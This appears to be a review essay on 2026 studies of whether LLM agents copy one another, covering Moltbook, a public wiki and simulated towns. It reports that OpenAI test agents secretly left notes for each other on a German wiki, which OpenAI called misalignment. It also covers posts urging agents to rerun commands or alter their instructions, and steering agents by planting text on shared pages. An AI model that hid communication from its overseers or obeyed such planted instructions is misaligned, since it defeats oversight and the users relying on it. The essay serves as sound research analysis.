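Moltbook, a discussion site for LLM agents, opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment, vote and gather in topical communities called submolts, while people are supposed only to watch. But every agent has an owner, who writes its instructions and can tell it what to post. A pattern on Moltbook may therefore come from the agents, their owners or the site itself.

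The site's influence is easy to overlook. Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that stays active on the owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality in one file and installs another from Moltbook. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe the resulting routine:

1. A timer wakes the agent, by default every 30 minutes.
2. The agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook.
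3. It works through the list, which includes reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.
4. It notes the time and stops until the timer next goes off.

Moltbook's instructions also suggested topics, such as "start a discussion about AI/agent life", so an agent that wrote about its own existence may just have been following instructions.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that Moltbook had over 150,000 registered agents within three days. But registering an agent took only one unauthenticated request, and the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered by early February, an average of 88 each. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented by 6 October, about 12 per cent of the 1.5 million.

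On 29 January an agent started Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans and moulting, by announcing that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. Other agents discussed their own consciousness or declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also amazed. Doubts followed within days. The news site 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent, and Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a 6 February article in MIT Technology Review titled "Moltbook Was Peak AI Theater".

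Meta acquired Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. The site is still running but is much less active. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. In early October the agents still wrote about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active daily.

### Interaction without influence

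In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether taking part in Moltbook changes an agent. They used 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from before 9 February. Like Hashemi and Macy, they represented the meaning of each post as a vector and compared the vectors.

The overall mix of subjects on the site settled quickly. Within days, the average vector of one day's posts was almost identical to the next day's. But individual posts remained quite different from one another, and new words and phrases kept replacing old ones.

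The site's average could stay stable even if individual agents were changing in opposite directions, so Li, Li and Zhou compared the first half of each agent's posts with the second, for every agent with at least ten posts. Most agents changed only modestly and in no common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it. The most active agents changed least, partly because an average over many posts varies less by chance.

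To test whether votes influenced agents, the researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten. They asked whether the next ten posts were closer in meaning to the three with the highest scores and further from the three with the lowest:

NP = [d(next, low) − d(current, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(current, high)].

Here *d* is the distance between the average vectors of two sets of posts. If an agent's distance from its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and its distance from its unpopular ones rises from 0.30 to 0.32, NP is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, which would suggest that it is learning what others like. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the scores within each group of ten and recalculated NP. The real and shuffled results almost completely overlapped, and both were centred on zero.

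Li, Li and Zhou tested comments similarly. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they measured how similar that post was to the agent's previous 20 posts and to its next 20. They did the same for a random post from that day that the agent had not commented on, to account for news that everyone was discussing. Commenting on a post made no measurable difference to what the agent wrote afterwards. They call this "interaction without influence".

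The site also did not develop lasting leaders. The agents that attracted the most attention changed from day to day, and when the researchers published 45 posts asking for recommendations of users or posts, only one drew valid answers. The attention that agents did receive is hard to interpret, because *MoltGraph* (2026) links the most commented-on agent in the data, eudaemon_0, to the X account of Moltbook's founder. That account had 2,328 agents, many of them for maintenance and testing.

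The baselines are a strength of this study, but its tests could miss some kinds of influence. An agent can respond to votes only if its posts receive votes and it sees them. In a later and larger dataset, the median post had a score of zero, so popular and unpopular posts may barely differ in score in many groups of ten. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads. The vote test may therefore show that feedback rarely reached the agents rather than that they would ignore it.

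Averaging also dilutes small effects. Suppose an agent comments on a post and then writes 20 of its own. If one closely imitates the original, with a similarity of 0.9, and the others have a similarity of 0.2, the average rises by only 0.035. A borrowed phrase would raise it even less. Agents may also have read the random posts in the baseline, since reading without commenting leaves no public trace. If so, the comparison subtracts part of the influence it is meant to detect.

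### Signs of adaptation

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied nearly the same two weeks and concluded that agents adapt to local norms and respond strongly to rewards. The three parts of their evidence vary in quality.

They first looked for templates. In each of 90 submolts, they grouped similar posts, chose the tightest group and gave its ten most central posts to a language model, which judged that about 91 per cent of submolts had a clear template. But the ten most typical posts from the tightest group would probably share a template in almost any collection, and the study had no baseline of randomly mixed posts. The templates also differed between submolts, but this need not come from adaptation. Since 84.6 per cent of agents took part in only one submolt, each submolt may have its own template because its agents and subject are different.

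Second, Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with their profile descriptions. Among 3,528 agents, average similarity fell from 0.343 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.240 afterwards, and 73.5 per cent of the agents drifted away from their descriptions. But similarity falls over time anyway. Elsewhere in the study, the running average for all agents active for at least five days, whether or not their posts had been upvoted, fell from 0.526 on the first day to 0.484 on the fifth. This is probably partly because new agents introduce themselves, so their early posts resemble their profiles. Measuring the effect of upvotes would require comparing these agents with similar ones whose posts received few votes.

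The claim that rewards make agents post more has a similar weakness. On average, only 30.6 per cent of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one.

The third result, on antagonism, is more persuasive. When a post attacked another agent, 14.6 per cent of the comments below it were also hostile, compared with 5.2 per cent below other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 11.6 per cent of later comments were too, compared with 3.0 per cent when it was not. Some subjects may provoke hostility in any agent, so these comparisons do not prove contagion. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) gives the same warning about links between replies. Comparing threads on the same subject, with and without a hostile first comment, would be a better test.

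De Marzo and colleagues looked for patterns across the whole site over eight months. A few posts attracted enormous discussions while most attracted little, as on Reddit, and new comments became rarer roughly in proportion to a post's age, as on Twitter. However, a discussion ten times as large had only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook (10 to the power 0.79), compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. This held when the researchers allowed for downvotes, the author's standing and the age of the post.

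De Marzo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to agents that follow majorities and prefer popular content. That fits the laboratory evidence on conformity, but Moltbook's feed can also rank posts by score. Popular posts then get more readers, so attention becomes concentrated even if the agents themselves have no preference for popular content. The regularities show that a population of agents can produce humanlike statistics, but not that its members learn from one another.

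A more direct measure of spread gives conflicting results. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) identified 10,323 cascades on Moltbook, nearly all of them involving phrases or memes. In one statistical model, agents were more likely to adopt an item the more often they had been exposed to it, up to a point. If exposure is a simple count, the published coefficients imply a probability of about 1 per cent after one exposure and 9 per cent after ten. But in another analysis in the same paper, each additional exposure was associated with a 47 per cent lower rate of adoption. The effect of exposure itself is hard to isolate because agents that are often online both see and write more.

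### How both results can be true

These studies measured different things over different periods. The hostility appears within a single thread, where an agent has the earlier comments in its context when it replies. Li, Li and Zhou looked at the agent's next 20 posts, most of which it wrote with other text in its context. An agent could react strongly to a comment and retain nothing from it. Vaid's cheating agents likewise passed on little of the habit through their written notes.

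How much Moltbook agents remember is unclear. Li, Li and Zhou list the site as having agents with memory, but Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents have no memory that lasts between sessions. OpenClaw agents belong to many owners, who may well have set them up differently.

Communities can also change without their members changing. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 active submolts for about 18 weeks. The submolts' vocabularies grew steadily further apart. Posts within a submolt became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in 8, while the site as a whole grew more diverse. Yet agents that stayed active for at least ten weeks did not converge. Newcomers' first posts already resembled those in their chosen submolt (a similarity of 0.47, against 0.34 for another submolt picked at random), and agents whose posts fitted in stayed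 slightly longer (3.69 weeks against 3.40).

Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities became distinct mainly by attracting and keeping suitable agents. If so, Feng and colleagues' finding of local templates is consistent with Li, Li and Zhou's finding that agents on the same site did not change. But the evidence on newcomers is ambiguous, because an agent can read a submolt before first posting there. Its first post may fit because the agent chose a suitable community or because it imitated what it had just read. This fit persisted among agents with uninformative profiles, but either explanation could account for that.

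Even simple descriptions of Moltbook depend on which conversations researchers count. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6 per cent of conversations were flat, meaning that no reply ever received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2 per cent of discussions with at least 25 comments were flat. Most conversations on Moltbook are much smaller than that, so the typical one is flat.

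Agents also behave alike because they all download the same checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instructions to identify six changes in 40 days. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. The number of posts per day halved after the checklist was redesigned in early March. A researcher who saw only the posts might have mistaken the drop for a new norm spreading from agent to agent.

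### Can timing reveal a human hand?

Ning Li used the timer to try to separate the owners' influence from the agents' own behaviour. An agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, whereas an owner who prompts it at odd moments should make its posting irregular. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

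About 18 per cent of authors, or 9,838 accounts, had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous (about 3 per cent of all authors) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (about 10 per cent of all authors), with the rest in between.

The method assumes that a regular timer produces regular posts, but an agent that wakes up may decide not to post. If it posts with the same probability *p* each time it wakes, its expected score is

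√(1 − p).

An agent will typically count as autonomous only if it posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. One that wakes every 30 minutes and posts six times a day has a *p* of 1/8 and a score of about 0.94, so it would be classified as ambiguous even with no human involvement.

A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, for 44 hours by Li's count, and the resulting gap in posting makes the problem worse. An agent that posted every four hours before and after the outage, with one gap of 48 hours, would score 1.57 over ten intervals, including the gap, and 1.1 over the full two weeks of the study. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but does not mention removing the outage. If the gap remained in the data, this agent would count as human-influenced even though it otherwise posted at perfectly regular intervals.

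The opposite error is also possible, since an owner can write a script that posts on schedule. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular intervals in 99 of the 100 most active agents but judged the agents to be automated.

Li had no accounts whose true status was known, and the timing scores were unrelated to promotional content or to the characteristics of owners' accounts. The main check was therefore the outage, after which every agent needed its owner to log it in again. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of authors who posted in the first six hours after the site returned had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and takes this as confirmation that people ran those accounts. However, Li also writes that regular agents came back before the human operators and needed no manual set-up. These two accounts of the restart contradict each other, so they cannot both support the method.

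The dates are also inconsistent. Li puts the restart at 13:25 on 3 February, 68 hours after the breach rather than 44. A 44-hour outage would have ended on 2 February, when Li, Li and Zhou recorded 163,976 interactions. Li's "first six hours" may therefore have begun a full day after the site reopened.

Given these problems, 54.8 per cent is not a usable estimate of the share of agents that people were steering. The evidence for one large manipulation is much better because it does not rely on the scores. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4 per cent of those Li had collected by 5 February, and nearly all of them appeared on that day. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This strongly suggests a script, but because the wording varied, it is unclear whether one person ran it.

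The exact share is less certain because Li collected only some of the site's comments. But in Li, Li and Zhou's larger collection, two of the same accounts wrote about 18 per cent of the comments. Any study that treats each comment as one observation of agent behaviour therefore risks measuring the output of a few scripts.

### Tracing the famous themes

Li also searched for the first appearance of each of six themes that had made headlines, checked the posting pattern of the account behind it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage. Li classed a theme as probably human-seeded if the first account to post it had irregular timing or if the theme's share of content fell by more than half after the outage.

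| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Intermediate | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

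The fall in popularity is weak evidence of human seeding. Li attributes the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's own instructions, yet it declined more than Crustafarianism did. Fashions also fade without anyone withdrawing support, and the population of agents was changing rapidly.

Finding the first post does not show that later posts were based on it. Li's keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and many agents could have written about these independently, especially since the site had suggested the subject. The names in Crustafarianism are more distinctive, so agents are less likely to have invented them independently. But no study reviewed here traced these names from a post to an agent that read it and then to what that agent wrote.

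Li notes that 91 per cent of the material on these themes appeared in new posts, not replies, and concludes that people broadcast it. This does not follow, because an agent could also read about the Church of Molt and later write its own post on the subject.

### What human seeding leaves open

If a person wrote the founding post of Crustafarianism, that would refute the headline claim that agents spontaneously invented a religion. It would not show whether other agents learned the religion from the post or from each other. The news of Isabella's party in Smallville was also planted, and it still spread from agent to agent.

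Seeding is a more serious problem if owners kept doing it. Thousands of them were reading the same headlines and screenshots. If each told an agent to join the new religion, Crustafarianism spread among people, and the agents only published it. Owners could also have invented the new doctrines and decided which to repeat. *Machine Culture* treats people and machines as parts of one process, so this would still be cultural evolution in its sense, but it would be weak evidence of what agents do among themselves.

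Deliberate attempts to get agents on Moltbook to copy a text or follow its instructions mostly failed to spread. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched posts up to 18 March for texts that urged agents to repost them, change their own instructions or run a command. A language model checked the candidates, leaving about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors. In every group of similar texts, one agent or a few had written most or all of the copies, and others rarely reposted them. The most prominent text advertised a submolt and included a passage for readers to reproduce. These results are evidence that planting a text is not enough to create a tradition, although the search would have missed a habit that spread without asking anyone to copy it.

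The public archive cannot show how much of Crustafarianism passed between agents, because it lacks the owners' prompts and any record of what each agent read. Owners could supply both from their own logs. Researchers could then take the agents whose owners never mentioned the religion and compare those that had read about it on Moltbook with those that had not.

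## Copying on a public wiki and the spread of coined names

Records from a much smaller site contain most of what the Moltbook archive lacks. In May and June 2026, thousands of short-lived agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another on a public German-language wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had not intended this and called it an instance of misalignment. Four independent researchers, with help from the wiki's operator, later recovered every edit, including those on pages the moderator had deleted. Their record shows what each page and the wiki's list of recent edits contained just before an agent wrote something. The agents all ran in OpenAI's test system, so no owners were suggesting topics to them.

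De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used this record to measure how closely agents followed what they could see. Each agent had to answer five or six timed questions using public statistics websites, usually with a wait of ten to ninety minutes between questions. Agents that were ahead wrote the questions and their answers on wiki pages for agents behind them on the same task. No agent remembered anything after its test ended, and the median username was active for only two hours. The median page lasted about fifteen days before the moderator deleted it. One group of agents could therefore pass information to a later group only through the pages.

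The record contains 13,661 edits by agents under 3,099 usernames. Many of these agents were not taking the test, including a swarm of 753 that spent one evening posting links to a government dataset. De Marzo and colleagues therefore analysed only the 1,201 usernames with at least one edit to a page about the test questions. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with all 3,099.

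### Where to write

The wiki had no index, so an agent could find a page only by guessing its name or by using the feed, which listed the latest edits, newest first. For 403 of the 1,201 usernames, the first edit to a task page created a new page, and for the other 798 it added to an existing one.

Each time an agent chose an existing page, De Marzo and colleagues calculated each page's share of the last 100 lines of the feed. A page with 20 of the 100 lines was chosen about a fifth of the time. Across all choices, the slope of this relationship was 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportionality and 0 would mean a page's share of the feed made no difference.

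Pages with many lines in the feed have usually had many authors too, so agents might have chosen them for their popularity rather than for their visibility. The two effects can be separated because old edits drop out of the feed. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, a page with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of lines, having a few past authors made a page about 2.3 times as likely to be chosen, but having more, up to fifty, made no further difference.

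Picking random lines from the feed is enough to concentrate agents on a few pages. In a simulation, each newcomer created a page 26 per cent of the time, the same rate as on the wiki, and otherwise chose a page by picking a random line from the last 100 in the feed. Writing on a page adds a line to the feed, which makes the page more likely to be picked again. In the simulation, 2.8 per cent of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1 per cent on the wiki.

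De Marzo and colleagues conclude that agents picked from the lines they could see without evaluating the pages. I don't think the evidence establishes this. If a fifth of the active agents had the same task, they would write about a fifth of the recent edits, and about a fifth of the newcomers would be looking for notes on that task. Agents would then choose pages in proportion to each page's share of the feed, even if every agent went to the page it needed. Comparing pages that served the same task would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

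### What to call oneself

The wiki prompted every editor for a username, and the test gave the agents no guidance on choosing one. They built names from capitalised pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, only 256 of them distinct. The most common are "Open" (in 432 names), "AI" (409) and "Agent" (295).

Newcomers used a piece of a name about as often as it appeared in recent names. If "Scout" was in two of the last ten names, roughly two in ten newcomers used it. Older names mattered much less. When De Marzo and colleagues estimated the two effects together, the last 30 names had a weight of 0.83 and the 30 before them 0.19. The names of contributors to the page where a newcomer first wrote predicted the newcomer's name better than the feed did (0.64 against 0.37).

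De Marzo and colleagues then tried to reproduce the names with neutral copying, a standard model in the study of human culture:

1. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces.
2. With probability 1 − *ε*, it copies a piece at random from the last 30 names.
3. With probability *ε*, it invents a piece that nobody has used.

The best fit was *ε* = 0.07, or 7 per cent innovation. With that value, it is easy to work out what happens to a new piece. The last 30 names contain 90 pieces. While the new piece is among them, the next 30 newcomers choose 90 pieces between them, and each choice copies this particular piece with probability 0.93 × 1/90. On average the piece therefore leaves 0.93 copies of itself. Those copies leave copies in turn, so the expected number of uses is

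1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + … = 1/0.07 ≈ 14.

Few pieces get close to this average. The chance that nobody ever copies a new piece is (1 − 0.93/90)⁹⁰, or about 39 per cent, while a few pieces are used hundreds of times.

If agents never invented anything, a single piece would eventually replace all the others. In the simplest version of the model, each new use replaces an old one chosen at random, so a piece with share *r* is as likely to gain as to lose, and its expected share stays at *r*. Its share must end at either 1 or 0, so the probability that it ends at 1 is also *r*. A word with three of the first ten uses therefore has a 30 per cent chance of replacing all the others, regardless of its quality.

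The simulation produced 252 different pieces and 477 uses of the most common one, compared with 256 and 432 on the wiki. These matches are weak evidence, because De Marzo and colleagues chose *ε* to produce them. The same value also reproduced the frequencies of the other pieces, which is stronger evidence. The same model describes the turnover of human first names.

However, some of the agents could have arrived at the same pieces independently. An OpenAI agent doing research might well combine some of "Open", "AI", "Research" and "Agent" in its name without having seen another name. This tendency doesn't explain why fashions changed, with "Watcher" common on 17 June and "Scout" and "OECD" on 20 June. De Marzo and colleagues write that nothing distinguished the winners except that somebody used them first. But the OECD was also a source of the test questions, so a new batch of agents with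 OECD questions could have made that piece common without any copying. "Scout" is a better example because it has no obvious connection to a particular task.

### How to word a note

For the third choice, De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 conventions in which two forms served the same purpose. Two were pairs of names coined on the wiki, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of questions. Seven were pairs of near-synonyms, such as "relay" and "bridge". The other eight were habits of style, mostly typographic, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed".

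Agents tended to use whichever form was already on the page. In 348 cases, most earlier uses on the page had one form but most of the last 30 uses by other agents had the other, and the newcomer followed the page 72 per cent of the time. When an agent had used one near-synonym and then came to a page that mostly used the other, it switched 77 per cent of the time. For coined names and habits of style, it switched about half the time.

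As a result, the wiki's pages were fairly consistent internally but differed from one another. A shared model alone cannot explain this, since it should produce much the same mixture of forms on every page.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the choice between form A and form B with one equation:

P(A) = m_A + (1 − m_A − m_B) r.

Here *r* is A's share of the uses the agent can see. The agent writes A out of habit with probability m_A, writes B out of habit with probability m_B, and otherwise copies a visible use at random. If m_A and m_B are both zero, this is pure neutral copying.

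Let A be "CONFIRMED" and B be "confirmed". An agent that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time, so m_A is 0.14. For the eight habits of style, m_A and m_B added up to 0.28 on average, so assume m_B is also 0.14. If 80 per cent of the uses on a page are in capitals, the next agent writes "CONFIRMED" with probability 0.14 + 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.716. If all of them are in capitals, the probability is 0.86.

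In this example agents capitalise less often than they see others do it, so the share of capitals tends to fall. It stops falling, on average, when P(A) equals *r*:

r = m_A + (1 − m_A − m_B) r
(m_A + m_B) r = m_A
r = m_A / (m_A + m_B).

The resting share here is 0.14/0.28, or one half. If m_A were 0.21 and m_B were 0.07, it would be three-quarters. The resting share depends only on the model's tendencies, not on what the first agent wrote.

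### Why the first writer matters more for coined words

A page may take a very long time to reach its resting share. Suppose it already contains *n* uses. One more use changes the expected share from *r* to (n r + P(A))/(n + 1), and this reduces the gap between the page's share and the resting share by the factor

1 − (m_A + m_B)/(n + 1).

When the habits are weak, each new use closes very little of the gap. Each use also closes less than the one before, because it makes up a smaller share of the page. The last two columns of the table apply this calculation from the first use onwards, assuming that agents look only at the page.

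| Kind of convention | Average m_A + m_B | Gap left after 20 uses | Gap left after 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | 0.09 | 79% | 68% |
| Near-synonyms | 0.23 | 54% | 38% |
| Habits of style | 0.28 | 47% | 30% |

Agents that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" 5 per cent of the time. If agents that saw only "R4" wrote "#4" 4 per cent of the time, the average for coined names, the share of "R4" would eventually settle at 0.05/0.09, or 56 per cent. But after 20 uses, the expected share of "R4" is still about 91 per cent if the first agent on a page writes "R4", and about 12 per cent if it writes "#4". For "CONFIRMED", the corresponding shares are 74 and 26 per cent, so the first agent's choice matters much less.

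If both habits are zero, the formula for the resting share becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The page then has no particular mixture that it tends to return to, and the outcome depends on who wrote first and on chance.

De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone who writes early on the pages that agents will read can steer the group without access to the models or their instructions. New procedures and new claims about the right answer would be especially easy to plant, because agents have no competing habits. This prediction follows from the equation, but nobody has tested it by planting a form on the wiki and watching what happened. Such a test would be easy to run on a copy of the wiki with new agents.

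The equation fits coined names and near-synonyms better than it fits habits of style. It implies that the chance of writing a form rises with the form's share of the page at a slope of 1 − m_A − m_B. This predicted slope is 0.91 for coined names, 0.77 for near-synonyms and 0.72 for habits of style. The slopes measured from each username's first use of a convention were 0.94, 0.79 and 0.86, respectively. The mismatch for habits of style may arise because De Marzo and colleagues also included later uses when estimating m_A and m_B, by which time agents had formed their own habits.

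All these slopes are below 1, so agents on the wiki did not exaggerate majorities, unlike most models in the laboratory conformity experiments. The reason for the difference is unclear. The wiki agents were writing notes for a purpose and could pick up wording incidentally, but the studies also used different models.

### What the wiki's record leaves out

De Marzo and colleagues had no log of what the agents read, so they reconstructed what was available to each agent and showed that it predicts what the agent wrote. But an agent that wrote "R4" on a page full of "R4" may have read the page carefully, glanced at its last line, or picked up the form somewhere else.

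Agents on the same page also tended to have the same task, so they may have used the same sources and copied conventions from those sources, not from one another. For example, if one statistics site prints "1,234" and another prints "1234", agents who copied the format of their source would make each page consistent and different pages unlike, just as agents who copied one another would. On the wiki, the probability that two uses of a convention matched was 0.19 higher if they came from the same page. In the simulation of the patchwork, where copying and habit were the only causes, it was only 0.15 higher. Shared sources could account for some of the difference.

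Usernames also don't match agents exactly, because some agents changed their names during a test and different agents sometimes used the same generic name. Renaming could inflate the measured copying as well as weaken it, although De Marzo and colleagues say it can only weaken it. If an agent writes "R4" under the name "ScoutJan12", renames itself "ScoutJan13" and writes "R4" again on the same page, the analysis counts a newcomer that has copied both a name and a convention, even though one agent has repeated itself. The size of this effect depends on how often agents renamed themselves, which is unknown.

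*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) describes another pitfall in analyzing the same data. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited a page at nearly the same time more often than chance would predict. The first version of the test kept only pairs of edits by different usernames and then counted how many pairs were by different usernames, which was necessarily all 2,286,667. Shuffling the usernames produced some pairs with matching names, so the real data looked significantly coordinated (p ≈ 0.0005), as it would have whatever the agents had done. The corrected test gave the opposite result, with edits close together in time coming from the same username more often than chance would predict.

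The corrected result is consistent with the evidence of copying, because agents can copy notes that others wrote hours earlier. But it suggests that one busy agent may have written much of what a newcomer saw on a page, so the apparent majority for "R4" could be one agent's preference repeated several times. De Marzo and colleagues counted uses rather than authors, so their results can't show whether newcomers responded to how many agents used a form or only to how often it appeared.

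### Why coined names are the best test

Coined names make it easier to tell copying from a model default. On a page where every earlier use is A, an agent writes A with probability 1 − m_B. It would have written A with probability m_A even if every earlier use had been B. The proportion of uses that depends on what was on the page is therefore

(1 − m_A − m_B)/(1 − m_B).

With the figures used above, the share of uses that depend on having seen the form is 0.91/0.96, or 95 per cent, for "R4" and 84 per cent for "CONFIRMED". For a form that the model has a strong bias towards, with invented values of 0.6 for m_A and 0.1 for m_B, the share is 33 per cent, so most of the agents using it would have used it anyway. If m_A is zero, the share is 100 per cent.

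De Marzo and colleagues write that an agent cannot use a form coined on the wiki without having seen it. This is true of a very unusual name, but "R4" is an obvious abbreviation of "round 4", and a model could easily produce it unaided. The class of coined forms also contains only two conventions.

A new name can still be a model's default choice, like the story title that several of Anthropic's agents chose. In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) describes naming a word game "Glyphfall" and then repeatedly finding other games with that name. GitHub had no projects with that name before 2026 but had fifteen by November of that year. Two of the other developers said that an AI had suggested it. In a small, informal test, Schipper then gave 19 models ten naming tasks, in 505 runs, and found that different models often chose the same names.

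### Coined names in towns, grid worlds and Moltbook

A larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026), looked for new names without choosing the conventions in advance. It followed names that agents coined in 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds (simple simulated worlds divided into squares) and one public social network, Moltbook.

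Agents coined many names in all three settings, but few became shared. A reader who hears only about the names that spread may wrongly assume that agents copy whatever they read. The failures don't imply that agents rejected bad names, because neutral copying also predicts that many inventions will fail to spread.

Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. Copying would produce both patterns, but nearby agents may also face the same situation and have the same reason to name something. The association is therefore weaker evidence of copying than deliberately planting a name and tracking its spread would be. Shorter names spread more often in the towns and on Moltbook, which may be because agents prefer them or because they tend to refer to things that agents mention often.

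The names that spread across a town within hours were mostly names of tools and proposals. In the towns Baronchelli describes in *Neuralese in plain English* (2026), an agent could build a tool and propose it, and if the town voted to register it, any agent could use it by name. Agents built 50 such tools, 29 of which were used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. The spread of these names is poor evidence of a linguistic convention, because agents had to use a tool's name to use the tool. It is better evidence that agents adopted one another's inventions.

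A name can also move from conversation into a tool. The agents in one town called a claim a "clean null" if a sound test of it had found no effect. One agent then made "CLEAN_NULL" a result code in a grading tool. Agents that used the tool could then encounter the term without having read the conversations it came from. To understand a result, they would need to know what the tool counted as a sound test.

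About half of the coined names that became widespread during Moltbook's first two weeks appeared again in April or later, according to Baronchelli. The original posts probably didn't stay in any agent's context that long, but owners or the site's archive could have helped preserve the names. Agents also coined names on the message board they shared during OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

In most of these settings, nobody can tell whether the same names would have appeared if the agents had started again. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, raises this problem with Emergence World, an experiment that ran eight simulated worlds, each with a small group of agents, for days or weeks. One group called independent reviewers "cold hands", and agents in another world said "the ledger remembers" to warn that past conduct would have consequences.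 No one told the agents to coin expressions or rewarded them for it. However, each world ran only once, so "cold hands" could be a local tradition or a phrase that these models would often produce in a town with reviewers.

Price and colleagues dealt with this problem in follow-up experiments with many separate populations of ten agents. The agents in each population played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen models used ordinary words such as "red" and "green" for the objects, although they had no information about colour and nothing about an object made one word more suitable than another.

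In 20 new populations, two agents from the same population used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time during the last 20 rounds. For agents from different populations, the figure was 16 per cent, even after the researchers paired objects across populations so that the words matched as often as possible. If every population had used the same six words and only assigned them to different objects, this pairing would have removed most of the difference. The populations must therefore have settled largely on different words.

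The 16 per cent is roughly the agreement that the shared model and the rules of the game produce without contact. The other 47 percentage points must come from something that differed between populations, and since the objects had no features, the obvious candidate is what the agents had said to one another. This is stronger evidence of copying than anything in the wiki's record, though agents in the game needed to understand each other's words.

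*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) counts a regularity as a norm only if the outcome varies between runs. The guessing game meets that requirement, but each population had only ten agents, so chance could easily have led them to different outcomes. Larger populations might reach the same outcome as one another more often, as they did in the naming game.

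## How texts change as agents pass them on

An agent can copy a name like "R4" exactly, but it usually rewrites a longer text before passing it on. Psychologists study how texts change this way with transmission chains, which Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932. The first participant reads a text and writes a version of it, the second reads only that version and writes another, and so on. Researchers then compare the versions with the original and with those from other chains.

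In one experiment in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, 1,080 people formed 360 chains of three. Half of the chains began with a neutral story and half with the same story with one change, such as a disease outbreak that came from contaminated feces. Comparing the two shows whether the added detail survives better. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, such studies have found that people pass on negative information more than positive, social more than nonsocial, and details that fit stereotypes more than details that don't. Researchers call these preferences content biases.

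A long chain can also reveal a preference too weak to notice in one person. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which each participant learned an artificial language from the previous participant's output. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared from the language, although each learner had only a weak tendency to remove it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) lists other chains that have produced musical structure and the regularities in colour names that many cultures share.

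### What ChatGPT kept in 2023

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT the material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to summarise and shorten a story, then repeated the request with each new summary, for three steps in all. They ran five of these chains per experiment. The last column of the table gives the coefficients of their statistical models in percentage points.

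| Content that ChatGPT favoured | Example | Extra share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with gender stereotypes | A wife cooks for a dinner party | 6 |
| Negative, over positive | A passenger sits next to a man with a nasty cold | 12 |
| Social, over nonsocial | A student has an affair with a professor | 32 |
| Related to a threat | A shoe strap can cause sprained ankles | 52 |
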